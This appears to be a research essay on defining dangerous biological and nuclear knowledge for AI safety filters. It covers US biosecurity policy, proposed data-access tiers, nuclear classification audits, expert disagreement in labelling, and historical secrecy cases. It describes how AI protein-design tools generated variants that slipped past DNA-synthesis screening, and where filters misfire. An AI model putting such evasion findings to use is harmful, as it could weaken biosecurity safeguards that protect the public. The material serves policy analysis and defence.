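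The policy mostly doesn't cover AI research. Work done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has named as a concern. The policy does apply if a scientist proposes to make the designed agent. The White House chose to have a group of agencies monitor AI in biology instead of banning funds for it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

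### Predicting a result before the experiment

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, describes the older policies as complex and subjective and the new one as a single, clear standard. Scientists now have one document to read instead of several, but deciding whether a project falls under the policy may be harder because they can no longer start by looking up a name.

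Suppose a team finds a mutation in a virus from farm animals and wants to know whether it changes which species the virus can infect. Under the 2014 policy, the team could check in a minute whether the virus was among the 15 agents. If it was, they would have to judge whether the experiment would probably alter the virus's range of hosts, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. Under the 2026 policy, the team has to make that prediction without checking a list first.

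Under the policy, a project "has the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The policy gives no number, so one expert might fairly draw the line at a 1% chance and another at 10%. The team must then predict whether the outcome could seriously harm public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and weigh any help the work might give to vaccines or treatments. If a project unexpectedly turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

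Nuclear reviewers usually have an easier job because a central office has already made the prediction for each topic and written it into a guide. Biology's policies leave that judgement to each scientist and institution, project by project. Two universities can therefore reach different answers about similar experiments, and neither answer becomes a rule for later cases.

The 2026 policy could slowly change that. Its independent review body will serve the whole government, may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared their work harmless, and must report publicly on its recommendations each year. If the reports are detailed enough, they could add up to something like a guide. But the body must leave out anything that might compromise national security, and borderline cases are presumably the most likely to contain such details.

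Broad rules also cover harmless work. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal summary, institutions that take federal life-science money have to check all their life-science research against the definitions, including projects that don't already look risky. Infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. An AI filter built on the same definitions would also restrict harmless work by vaccine researchers.

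The difficulty depends on the kind of filter. A training-data filter screens finished papers and datasets, so the result of the experiment is already known, but it is uncertain how much a model would gain from reading it. A conversation filter may have to assess a user's plan for an experiment that nobody has done, as a grant reviewer does, but with less time and no way to interview the scientist.

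### Five levels for pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) classifies data instead of organisms or experiments. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) rank data by how much they are expected to help an AI model gain dangerous biological abilities. The name echoes the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

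| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything outside the levels below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, spread from animals to people and survival in the environment, for viral families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove who they are |
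| BDL-3 | How easily viruses spread, how severe they are and how they resist immunity or medicine, for families likely to infect people | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses from pandemic-prone families spread better, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than known natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest security |

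The levels depend heavily on whether data contains only genetic sequences or also records what those sequences do. For many viruses, genetic sequences alone are at BDL-1. A dataset that links sequences to measured effects, such as how well each variant spreads, is at a higher level. The reasoning is that cells and bodies are too complicated for a model to reliably predict these effects from the genome alone, so it should learn more from measurements. To support controlling data at all, Bloomfield and colleagues cite experiments in which biology models trained without certain viral data did worse on tasks involving those viruses.

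Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels a vocabulary and a set of hypotheses that need testing, and their examples of data at each level are preliminary. Some models already predict how well viruses will fare from sequences alone. If models trained on large amounts of plain sequence can generalise well enough, the distinction between sequence and function will no longer hold and the levels will need revision. A dataset's level would also depend on events, because Bloomfield and colleagues want policymakers to lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast data sharing can save lives.

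Another weakness of the definitions is that they rely on a standard Bloomfield and colleagues criticise in dual-use policies. Those policies ask scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider too vague for people without the right expertise to apply. Yet each of their own levels from BDL-1 upwards covers data from which an AI system is "reasonably anticipated" to learn certain things. This still requires a prediction, but about the abilities of a future model rather than the outcome of an experiment. That may be easier to test, since researchers can train models with and without a dataset and compare them.

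They propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into objective rules that name the viral families, types of data and quantities covered. Scientists would assign a level before collecting data, and a committee would check it within a guaranteed time. Scientists could appeal the committee's decision to an independent body. The rules would also apply to privately funded laboratories, whereas American biosafety and dual-use policies mostly apply to those that take federal money. This proposal is much closer to the nuclear arrangement, but the Board does not exist.

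For one purpose, the levels are a good first draft of the written boundary that biology lacks. A developer of specialised biology models could use them to decide which viral datasets to leave out, without needing a security clearance or checking which organisms are on a government list. In that respect the levels are more useful than nuclear law's public texts, which leave the finer distinctions to closed guides.

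The data levels leave large gaps for other uses. The restricted levels describe only viruses, so data about anthrax bacteria would fall into BDL-0 as the text stands. The proposed controls cover newly created data but not existing public databases. A table of data types is also little help to a conversation filter, which must judge, for example, whether a request for help with a failed laboratory procedure comes too close to weapon-making. *BioTIER*, with its bands of test questions, suits that task better, though it has no official standing either.

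### Managed access

Most proposed controls on pathogen data are forms of managed access. A custodian keeps the sensitive material, checks who is asking and why, and releases it to people with a good reason, often with conditions. Unlike a security clearance, managed access does not require the government to own the information or the user to be a trusted citizen of one country.

At the stricter levels, Bloomfield and colleagues favour trusted research environments. An approved scientist sends a program to the data, which never leave the secure system, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already analyse medical records this way. Nobody has shown that it works for training large AI models, which would need expensive secure computers. The system could also frustrate scientists. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months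 to answer, and applicants have complained of arbitrary decisions with little chance of appeal.

Wittmann and colleagues applied managed access to their 2025 *Science* study of DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders against known dangerous sequences. The researchers used AI design tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and the software missed many of them. They then worked with the suppliers to improve the software, which afterward detected about 97% of the versions most likely to keep their harmful function. They did not make the proteins, so the figure depends on computer estimates of which ones would work.

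Publishing everything would have helped companies repair their software but might also have helped someone get past it. Wittmann and colleagues published the main findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation. Its reviewers ask applicants who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. The material is tiered by potential harm, and successful applicants sign agreements that limit how they may use it. The organisation may release material fully once it is no longer dangerous.

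Managed access has an advantage over nuclear secrecy for someone building an AI filter. The developer can apply for harmful examples, show them to labellers who have signed the agreement and discuss with them why each one is dangerous. The nuclear rule of silence hinders such discussions. But managed access is also weaker, because the penalty for a leak is probably a broken contract and a lost reputation, and the custodian can protect only unpublished material. The NNSA similarly gave its risk indicators to one company, Anthropic, in a limited release.

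The study also shows that a list of known dangerous sequences goes out of date if software can rewrite a dangerous protein so that it looks different and may still work. Officials have been moving beyond such lists. The health department's guidance, presented in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, covers sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity even if they come from an unregulated organism. On 2 October 2026, eleven days before a stricter federal standard was due, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that companies would soon have to catch sequences for what they do instead of what they resemble, and that the guidance explaining how had not appeared.

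A new national screening policy followed on 5 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. Harvard Medical School lists July 2027 as the deadline for NIH-funded scientists to start buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the policy. The policy covers only federally funded science, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes, so it doesn't apply to private buyers.

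### Definition without secrecy

Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because their main list is public, so an AI developer can use it in a filter without a security clearance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three schedules of toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents, while Schedule 3 contains some that industry makes in large quantities. Some entries cover whole families of related molecules. But inspectors mainly use the schedules to decide what to monitor. The treaty defines a chemical weapon more broadly, as any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as one, and chlorine, an early weapon of the First World War, is on none of the schedules. A list of names also doesn't settle which questions to block, because a medical student asking how doctors treat nerve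 agent poisoning and a person asking how to make the agent are both asking about a Schedule 1 chemical.

The chemical schedules and the select agent list are clear and public, but they define substances, so they are not enough for an AI filter, which has to sort knowledge about those substances. Nuclear classification guides do sort knowledge, topic by topic, which is why they look attractive as a model for AI filters. They exist partly because a government that punishes people for revealing secrets has to tell its own staff what the secrets are. The government has also paid reviewers for decades to settle doubtful cases.

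A definition can be useful without being secret. Bloomfield and colleagues and the *BioTIER* team published categories for biological data and biological questions, and a labeller could apply them now. But there is no official body to settle disputes over the categories and require others to follow its answers. Secrecy reduces the supply of dangerous text, but it also hides the best examples from the people who build the filter.

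One good argument for keeping part of a definition restricted is that the more precisely it identifies the most dangerous knowledge, the more it helps someone looking for that knowledge. Naming viral families and quantities of data, as the proposed Board would do, makes the labels more consistent but also shows attackers where to look. A custodian could publish the categories and release the most revealing examples only to approved developers, as Wittmann and colleagues did with their proteins.

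## How consistently people apply the rules

Reviewers can misapply even a clear classification guide. AI filters usually learn from examples that people have labelled, so they also learn the labellers' mistakes. Nuclear labels may be more reliable than biological ones, because nuclear reviewers have guides that settle many questions in advance, while biologists mostly judge each project afresh. But the two fields have kept such different records of their errors that their reliability is hard to compare.

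### Nuclear secrets on open shelves

In 1999 the Energy Department began searching files at the National Archives that other agencies had already declassified, and reporting any nuclear secrets it found to Congress. By 2006 its reviewers had gone through 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million, according to figures from the National Security Archive at George Washington University, passed on by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The table shows six batches and counts Restricted Data separately from Formerly Restricted Data, a related category that mostly covers military information such as where the weapons were.

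| Pages examined | Restricted Data pages found | Formerly Restricted Data pages found | Secret pages per million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 million | 80 | 760 | 8 | Department of Energy |
| About 28 million | 33 | 27 | 2 | Department of Energy |
| About 2 million | 21 | 297 | 159 | Department of Energy |
| 1,266,000 | 84 | 91 | 138 | Department of Energy |
| More than 150,000 | 16 | 99 | Up to 767 | Aftergood |
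| 4,031,160 | 339 | 854 | 296 | Department of Energy |

The Department of Energy found nine secret pages in 2,591,400 pages of microfilm, and 574 in a batch half that size. The rates probably differ so much because of which files the reviewers happened to open. Every one of these pages is an error of too little secrecy, in which someone opened a file that should have stayed closed.

The rates, all below 0.1%, measure how much of the public files is secret, not what share of the secrets the original reviewers missed. Suppose a million pages contain 1,000 secret ones, and reviewers catch 700 and release the other 300 by mistake. The public files would then hold about 300 secret pages per million, or 0.03%, even though the reviewers missed 30% of the secrets. Calculating a detection rate also requires the number of secret pages the reviewers caught, but the reports to Congress count only those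 released by mistake.

The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) describes secret pages released by mistake in 515 State Department and Army documents, all from 1950 to 1966. Of these documents, 307 had improper markings, which the department thinks may have contributed to their release. The other 208 apparently had proper markings but were still released.

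The same documents ran to 9,191 pages, of which only 1,193 (13%) contained nuclear secrets. Labelling the whole documents as harmful would mislabel most of their pages. Marking each paragraph separately would solve this problem, and officials must do so for most government secrets. But the DOE Office of Inspector General (2014) notes that the Atomic Energy Act excludes Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data from that requirement, so a nuclear document may have one label that also covers its routine pages.

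The department's reviewers also applied the guidance in force when they searched, so some releases may have been defensible when the files were first opened. An "error" in the reports is a disagreement between two reviewers, in which the department treats the later, more specialised one as right. The reports don't show whether two of the department's own specialists would agree.

### What the audits left out

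Audits of newer documents have mostly found errors in paperwork. In 2014 the DOE Office of Inspector General found marking errors in 65% of 231 documents and emails. Its *Followup Review of Controls Over the Department's Classification of National Security Information* (2017) sorted the errors in 232 items by seriousness. None had too little protection. Seventeen had major errors, a category that covers overclassification and wrong instructions about when to declassify. Another 153 had marking errors, such as a missing paragraph label. The inspectors thought none of the errors was likely to release a secret.

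Some of those marking errors had a single cause. An official marking guide contained an incorrect example, staff at one site built a template from it, and the mistake spread through their documents. Scattered errors would probably have little effect on an AI filter, because they tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. But the filter would learn a mistake that everyone copied from the same template as if it were part of the rule.

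Reviews of other agencies have come closer to measuring overclassification. FAS reports that in 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned the classification decisions in 29 of 111 Defense Department documents, or 26%. Most of the questions were about whether all the marked information met the criteria for secrecy, or about officials treating similar information differently within one document. Such inconsistent treatment is especially bad for a filter, because nearly identical passages would have opposite labels.

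None of these figures is a national error rate. The 2017 inspectors chose their sample by judgement, not at random, and GAO had earlier asked the Energy Department to disclose how it selected documents for its own classification inspections. The council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE 2019) reports that 10 of 13 inspectors general found problems with their agencies' self-inspections in 2013, and 10 of 13 did again in 2016, after the agencies had made corrections.

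A bigger gap for nuclear filters is that the 2017 review did not assess Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, even though they make up much of the department's secret weapons information. The archive searches covered both but looked only for secrets that had been released by mistake. So neither source gives a count of harmless pages marked as nuclear secrets. Marking harmless pages as secret is the error most likely to make a filter refuse a student's question.

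### The case against Formerly Restricted Data

Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, despite its name, and it accounts for nearly four-fifths of the secret pages in the six batches above. Aftergood (2006) says in *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* that the most common mistake was releasing the locations of historical weapons depots.

FAS urged the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, to support abolishing the Formerly Restricted Data category. The government has separate systems for ordinary national security information, Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, each with its own criteria for classifying and releasing information. The energy secretary can release Restricted Data when doing so poses no "undue risk", but must decide jointly with the Defense Department that releasing Formerly Restricted Data poses no "unreasonable risk".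 When one file contains several kinds of secret, declassification almost stops. Historians told the board that the Formerly Restricted Data category also keeps important historical information from the public, often for irrational reasons.

The Energy Department's head of classification told the board that earlier officials had considered moving the category into the ordinary system or splitting it between the other two. They left it alone because they thought a split would take too much money and effort and Congress was unlikely to change the law. Reviewers had also just found unmarked nuclear secrets in open files, which made it a bad time to relax the rules.

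These are mostly reasons why change would be difficult. The Department of Energy makes a better case for the secrecy itself in its 2007 report. It argues that the information could help an adversary judge the strength of the American arsenal, and that revealing where the United States kept weapons abroad could break agreements with the host countries. Neither reason has much to do with whether the information would help someone build a bomb.

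That makes the category a poor label for an AI filter, but a developer could not safely ignore it, because it covers the design of arming and safety systems inside weapons as well as old depots and stockpile numbers. Splitting the category by danger would help a filter much more than abolishing it would, but officials rejected a split as too much work.

The Restricted Data that got out is more worrying. Most of it described American weapons from the 1950s and 1960s, and the department says those designs are the easiest for a country seeking its first weapon to use. A document's age is therefore a bad guide to whether it is harmless.

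### A machine that learns state secrets

If officials apply secrecy rules consistently, a machine should be able to learn the pattern from their decisions. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s. Diplomats had marked each one Unclassified, Limited Official Use, Confidential or Secret. The set contained no Top Secret cables and none that the government still withheld.

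Souza and colleagues gave their program the words of each cable, along with its subject line, keywords, sender and recipient, and the office responsible for it. They used only information that would have been available before the cable went out. They tried twelve kinds of model and combined the best seven, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. They then tested the combination on cables that it had not seen in training. They repeated the exercise with four definitions of a secret:

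| What the program had to find | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Official Use, Confidential or Secret, among all cables | 90% | 19% | 89% |
| Confidential or Secret, among all cables | 78% | 8% | 84% |
| Secret, among all cables | 62% | 1% | 80% |
| Confidential or Secret, with Limited Official Use cables removed | 92% | 6% | 93% |

Souza and colleagues summarise the first result as catching 90% of classified cables with under 11% false positives. Their 11% is the share of flagged cables that were actually unclassified (one minus the precision). Filter developers usually define the false-positive rate as the share of all unclassified cables that are wrongly flagged, which was about 19% for this program.

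Almost two-thirds of the cables had some restriction, which kept the program's precision high. If only one in a thousand messages to a chatbot were sensitive, the same program would raise about 200 false alarms for every message it correctly flagged.

The last row of the table is some evidence that written definitions help. Presidential orders of the period defined Secret and Confidential by the damage a leak could do, and gave examples for Secret, but Limited Official Use had no such definition. When Souza and colleagues removed the Limited Official Use cables, the false-positive rate fell from 19% to 6%. Part of that drop probably occurred because removing the middle of any scale makes the two ends easier to tell apart.

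The program also did well partly by learning who was talking to whom. Using only the sender and recipient, it could find 95% of the restricted cables, although a third of the cables it flagged were false alarms. A conversation filter usually has no equivalent information about who the user is.

Some of the program's apparent mistakes were actually made by officials. Among the unclassified cables that the program was most confident should be secret, Souza and colleagues found hundreds with the wrong label in the database. One was a report on Japanese unease about American inspection of nuclear facilities, and its text showed that it had been Confidential. Conversely, a diplomat had marked a hotel booking in Cairo as Secret. The trip may have been sensitive, but no filter could tell that from the text of the booking. Messages marked Secret were also more than three times as likely as the least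 restricted ones to be missing from the database, so the program had the fewest examples of the messages it was most important to identify.

Diplomatic secrecy is only a rough stand-in for nuclear secrecy. Diplomats keep secrets about negotiations, informants and relations between governments. About 15% of cables on Middle Eastern countries were Secret, against 2% for Latin America, clearly because of politics rather than technical content. Much of this secrecy expires when the negotiation ends, whereas a weapon design from 1955 still works. Nuclear reviewers have topic-by-topic guides and a technical vocabulary, which might make their labels easier to learn. But nuclear secrets share that vocabulary with a large open science, whereas music and meat exports, two subjects that diplomats almost never marked Secret, don't share a vocabulary with arms talks.

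The study can't show how closely two officials would agree about the same cable. Souza and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they had not yet seen a controlled experiment on that question, although the United States had spent over $16 billion on protecting secrets the year before. They recommended rigorous double-blind tests, since nobody can judge a machine's error rate without a human error rate to compare it with.

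### The vote on two bird flu papers

Biology's best-known dispute over what to keep secret took place in public. In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu, one from Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin. Both described mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that NIH agreed with it and that *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

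At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. By then both scientists had clarified and rewritten their papers, and board members had heard unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and received a secret security briefing. So the reversal doesn't prove that the members applied their standard carelessly the first time.

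The split over Fouchier's paper is harder to explain away, because everyone was reading the same text. The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority concluded that they did appear to, and that the paper would directly help someone misuse the research in the near term. Most members also thought that knowing the mutations could improve bird flu monitoring, while the minority feared that it might distract health officials from other mutations arising in nature.

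With a 12-to-6 split, two members picked at random would agree about 53% of the time, little better than chance. The members were experienced and had two days, frameworks the board had written for such decisions, and a chance to question the scientists. A contractor labelling thousands of questions for an AI company will have much less time and support.

### How far biology experts agree

A single famous vote may not be typical. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) tested agreement more systematically, using four real projects from an international student competition. Eighteen experienced reviewers and 49 students took part, and 8 to 11 of the reviewers assessed each project. They read a summary, answered questions adapted from the government's 2014 guide for institutions, and rated the project's risk on a five-point scale.

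For some projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts also chose among eight precautions, from more training to stopping the work. Two experts who had read the same project agreed on about 60% of the precautions, only slightly more than would be expected by chance. The average expert endorsed 2.43 of the eight, and two experts picking at random at that rate would agree on about 58%.

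The experts' estimates of how much of synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%. Their ratings of the four projects varied as much as the students' did. The students rated each project before and after working through the government's questions, and on average their ratings did not change. It seems that this kind of guidance can help reviewers organise their thinking without making them agree more.

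The outcome of a review could depend on who sits on the committee. Two of eight experts wanted to stop one project involving insects. If that reflects expert opinion in general, a random five-person committee would have a 24% chance of including nobody who wanted to stop it.

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* probably overstates how much reviewers disagree in practice. Its reviewers worked alone, could not question the scientists and saw only borderline projects, none of which fell under the official lists of agents and experiments. Reviewers would presumably agree more about obviously safe or obviously dangerous projects. But good labels matter most for filtering in borderline cases.

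Disagreement also affects which research anyone examines. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that many review systems rely on scientists to report their own risky work, although surveys suggest that few know how others could misuse it. What counts as worrying can also change after a controversy, as it did with a 2001 experiment on mousepox, a mouse virus. Labels from before and after a controversy may therefore follow different standards even if the written rules have not changed.

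Labellers in computer security also found it difficult to classify knowledge with both good and bad uses precisely, even though the field has no born-secret doctrine and no dangerous organisms. For *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of AI models on computer security tasks that can serve attack or defence, three people placed items on a scale. Any two of them chose the same level 52.5% of the time, and the same or a neighbouring level 86.8% of the time.

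Nothing in the nuclear record matches these studies. The archive searches compare one reviewer's decision with that of a higher authority, while the biology study compares the judgments of experts of equal standing. If 18 nuclear reviewers privately disagreed about a document, the Office of Classification would decide, and the file would contain only its decision. This probably makes the nuclear system more consistent, since later reviewers can follow that decision, but a single recorded decision could still be wrong.

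### What a filter learns from these labels

AI companies without clearances cannot train a filter on secret documents, so they get the government's labels indirectly, from published criteria or advice such as the NNSA's risk indicators. If that advice treated everything officially secret as harmful, a filter would learn to block questions about where the United States kept bombs in 1962. More examples would not help, because the labeling errors would all be in the same direction. The filter might still score very well in testing if the test questions came from the same source. To fix the labels, someone who knows the subject would have to sort the secret topics again by how much they would help a weapon-maker. The NNSA is well placed to do that, since its staff can see both the secrets and the reasons for keeping them.

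Disputed labels cause a different kind of failure. Suppose a company asks three experts to label each question and takes the majority answer, and suppose experts as a whole split two to one on a certain kind of question, as they did over Fouchier's paper. About a quarter of the time, at least two of the three will come from the minority, and the question will get the minority's label. The filter is then trained on similar questions with conflicting labels, so it will tend to give them middling scores. The developer will decide what happens to these questions by choosing a threshold, perhaps without realising that this settles a dispute among experts.

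A developer can instead record how the experts split and send such questions to a person, or appoint someone to make a ruling that later labellers must follow. The Energy Department uses roughly the second method, which doesn't require secrecy.

Many test developers leave out disputed questions. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 questions in *BioTIER*, and each question had to pass three rounds of review and win consensus approval. This makes the labels reliable, with 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for general users and 144 that it should answer. But a filter's score on these questions is weak evidence of how it handles questions on which specialists disagree. Outsiders often can't check the labels, either. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), another biosecurity test, publishes two example evaluations and restricts access to the full set of 107. This is sensible for security,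 but it leaves other experts unable to say where they would have drawn the line differently.

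## Leaks, rediscovery and what is already public

Officials decide what counts as a nuclear secret, but they cannot stop other people from working it out, finding it in a library or printing it in a newspaper. Even then, the information usually stays legally secret. An AI filter that uses the legal definition will therefore block some text that anyone can read. Allowing everything already published would avoid this, but it would also let through published leaks.

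### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much secrecy hindered other countries from building nuclear weapons. The "Nth country" was the unknown country that would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records, with large parts blacked out.

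Livermore chose two young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, which a small nation could build in small numbers. They could use anything in the open literature, along with unclassified computing and technical help. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a committee member's facial expression might have told them they were on the right track. They had to avoid all secret information, but they needed security clearances because whatever they designed would be born secret.

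The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took almost three. In April 1967 the team held a "hypothetical test" of its final design. The declassified text concludes that a government with limited resources could develop a credible nuclear weapon, and the physicists thought theirs was credible even without a test explosion. James Frank, the experienced weapon designer who edited the report, later told them that their design would have produced a blast about the size of Hiroshima's.

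Nobody built the weapon, so this judgement was never tested, and the laboratory's own specialists did not fully agree with it. According to the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers wrote in a critique that the team's results disagreed with Livermore's detailed calculations, which were made with computer codes the team could not use. Censors removed too much of the critique for outsiders to tell how serious the disagreement was.

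The experiment is also weak evidence of what an ordinary person could do. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, which may have helped them. Their report has a passage on "possible security leaks" that they noticed there and in the open literature, but censors removed the details, so outsiders cannot rule out such help. Besides a design, the imaginary country needed plants to produce plutonium, which the report estimated would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run.

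The most telling part of the record for an AI developer is that the Energy Department deleted the whole bibliography, although every work the physicists were allowed to use was unclassified. The department was protecting the selection of works. A training-data filter that checked those books and articles one at a time against a list of secrets might find nothing to remove.

### A term paper and an Iraqi archive

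In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, tried something similar by himself because he needed a good mark in a seminar on arms control. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in the Princeton alumni magazine, Phillips gathered public material on building an atomic bomb and guessed at one part of the design. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who helped teach the seminar, was enthusiastic, and Phillips got an A. His design is much weaker evidence than the Livermore project, because no laboratory is known to have checked it and people at Princeton argued for months about whether it would work.

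The accounts differ on what the government did about it. Zhang and Henderson write that officials classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute. Time agrees, and says that Phillips's sources were all public but the document he compiled from them was top secret. Lange doesn't mention any of this, and says that Phillips and Dyson happily took the story to the press. Lange also says that the Pakistanis telephoned to ask for a copy, whereas Time says that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap the author, so parts of the story may have been exaggerated in retelling. According to FAS, officials have since used their power over privately produced nuclear information, most recently in 2001.

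Thirty years after Phillips's paper, the government itself published sensitive nuclear documents. In March 2006 the Bush administration opened a website for papers that American forces had captured in Iraq. Broad (2006), in *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site*, reports that Republicans in Congress had pressed for it, hoping to improve public understanding of the threat from Saddam Hussein. About a dozen of the papers dealt with Iraq's nuclear weapons research before the 1991 Gulf War. Scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained, and officials took down two documents. Two weeks later, in early November, officials closed the whole site after The New York Times asked about complaints. Cornwell (2006), in *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website*, reports that the United Nations' nuclear watchdog had also objected.

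Officials and specialists who looked at the same documents disagreed about how much damage publishing them had done. VOA reported the view of arms control officials that the papers went beyond what was available elsewhere. Aftergood (2006), in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, was sceptical, pointing out that reviewers had already cleared the documents for release, that the basics of bomb construction had long been public, and that people had raised similar alarms about other publications since the 1940s. It is impossible to say who was right without the papers. While they were online, a program copying web pages for an AI company's training data would have collected them with nothing to indicate that anyone objected.

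### The Progressive case

The longest public argument about what counts as a nuclear secret took place in a Wisconsin court in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist and activist, wanted to show that the way the hydrogen bomb worked was not really secret. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of a book on the history of nuclear secrecy, Wilson (2021) says that Morland had little training in physics and no security clearance. He interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had worked out the bomb's central idea with Stanislaw Ulam. Morland used what he learned to draw pictures of how the weapon worked.

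On 27 February his editors at *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

In court the government conceded that some of Morland's facts were public, but argued that the danger came from explaining certain ideas together, which no earlier publication had done. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, supported the government in a sworn statement. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the same material. Statements collected in *The United States vs. The Progressive* show how narrow the dispute was. By one count, the basic idea took up eleven lines of the manuscript. Some experts thought an independent panel might well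 find that many competent scientists could work out the idea from public documents and reasoning.

On 26 March the judge stopped publication (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). The First Amendment Encyclopedia counts this among the few American court decisions to do so. Warren concluded that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in putting it together, which meant knowing which facts were relevant and either asking the right questions or guessing correctly. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large, advanced industry, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country from exploring dead ends. He chose to risk wrongly stopping the article, which would damage the freedom of the press, rather than wrongly allowing it, which might help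 to bring about a nuclear war.

In June, the magazine argued that the ban should be lifted because officials had declassified two secret weapons reports by mistake, and the reports had stood on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them contained all three of the ideas that the government called the essential secret. In his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren still refused to lift the ban. He held that a mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain, and noted that the library had removed them as soon as officials noticed the mistake. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them first. Newspaper and magazine articles published since March had also touched on the ideas, but he thought them too vague and speculative to count.

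Under Warren's ruling, the information was still legally secret even though a visitor to Los Alamos could have read it. An AI filter cannot use his distinction between deliberate and accidental release, because the text is the same in both cases.

In September, the *Madison Press Connection* printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described the bomb. The government gave up its case one day later, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reports. *The Progressive*, which had spent $150,000 on lawyers, ran Morland's piece in its next issue. According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, Energy Department officials were more interested in finding out who had leaked the information than in prosecuting the newspaper. They believed that some of it had come from the government's own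 secret court filings.

Wellerstein (2015) suspects in *H-bomb headaches* that the government used Hansen's letter as an excuse to avoid a bad ruling on appeal. He adds that Morland's version became the standard picture of the weapon, apparently because the government had tried so hard to suppress it. In *From classified to commonplace*, he recounts how the secret later turned up all over the internet and in children's textbooks.

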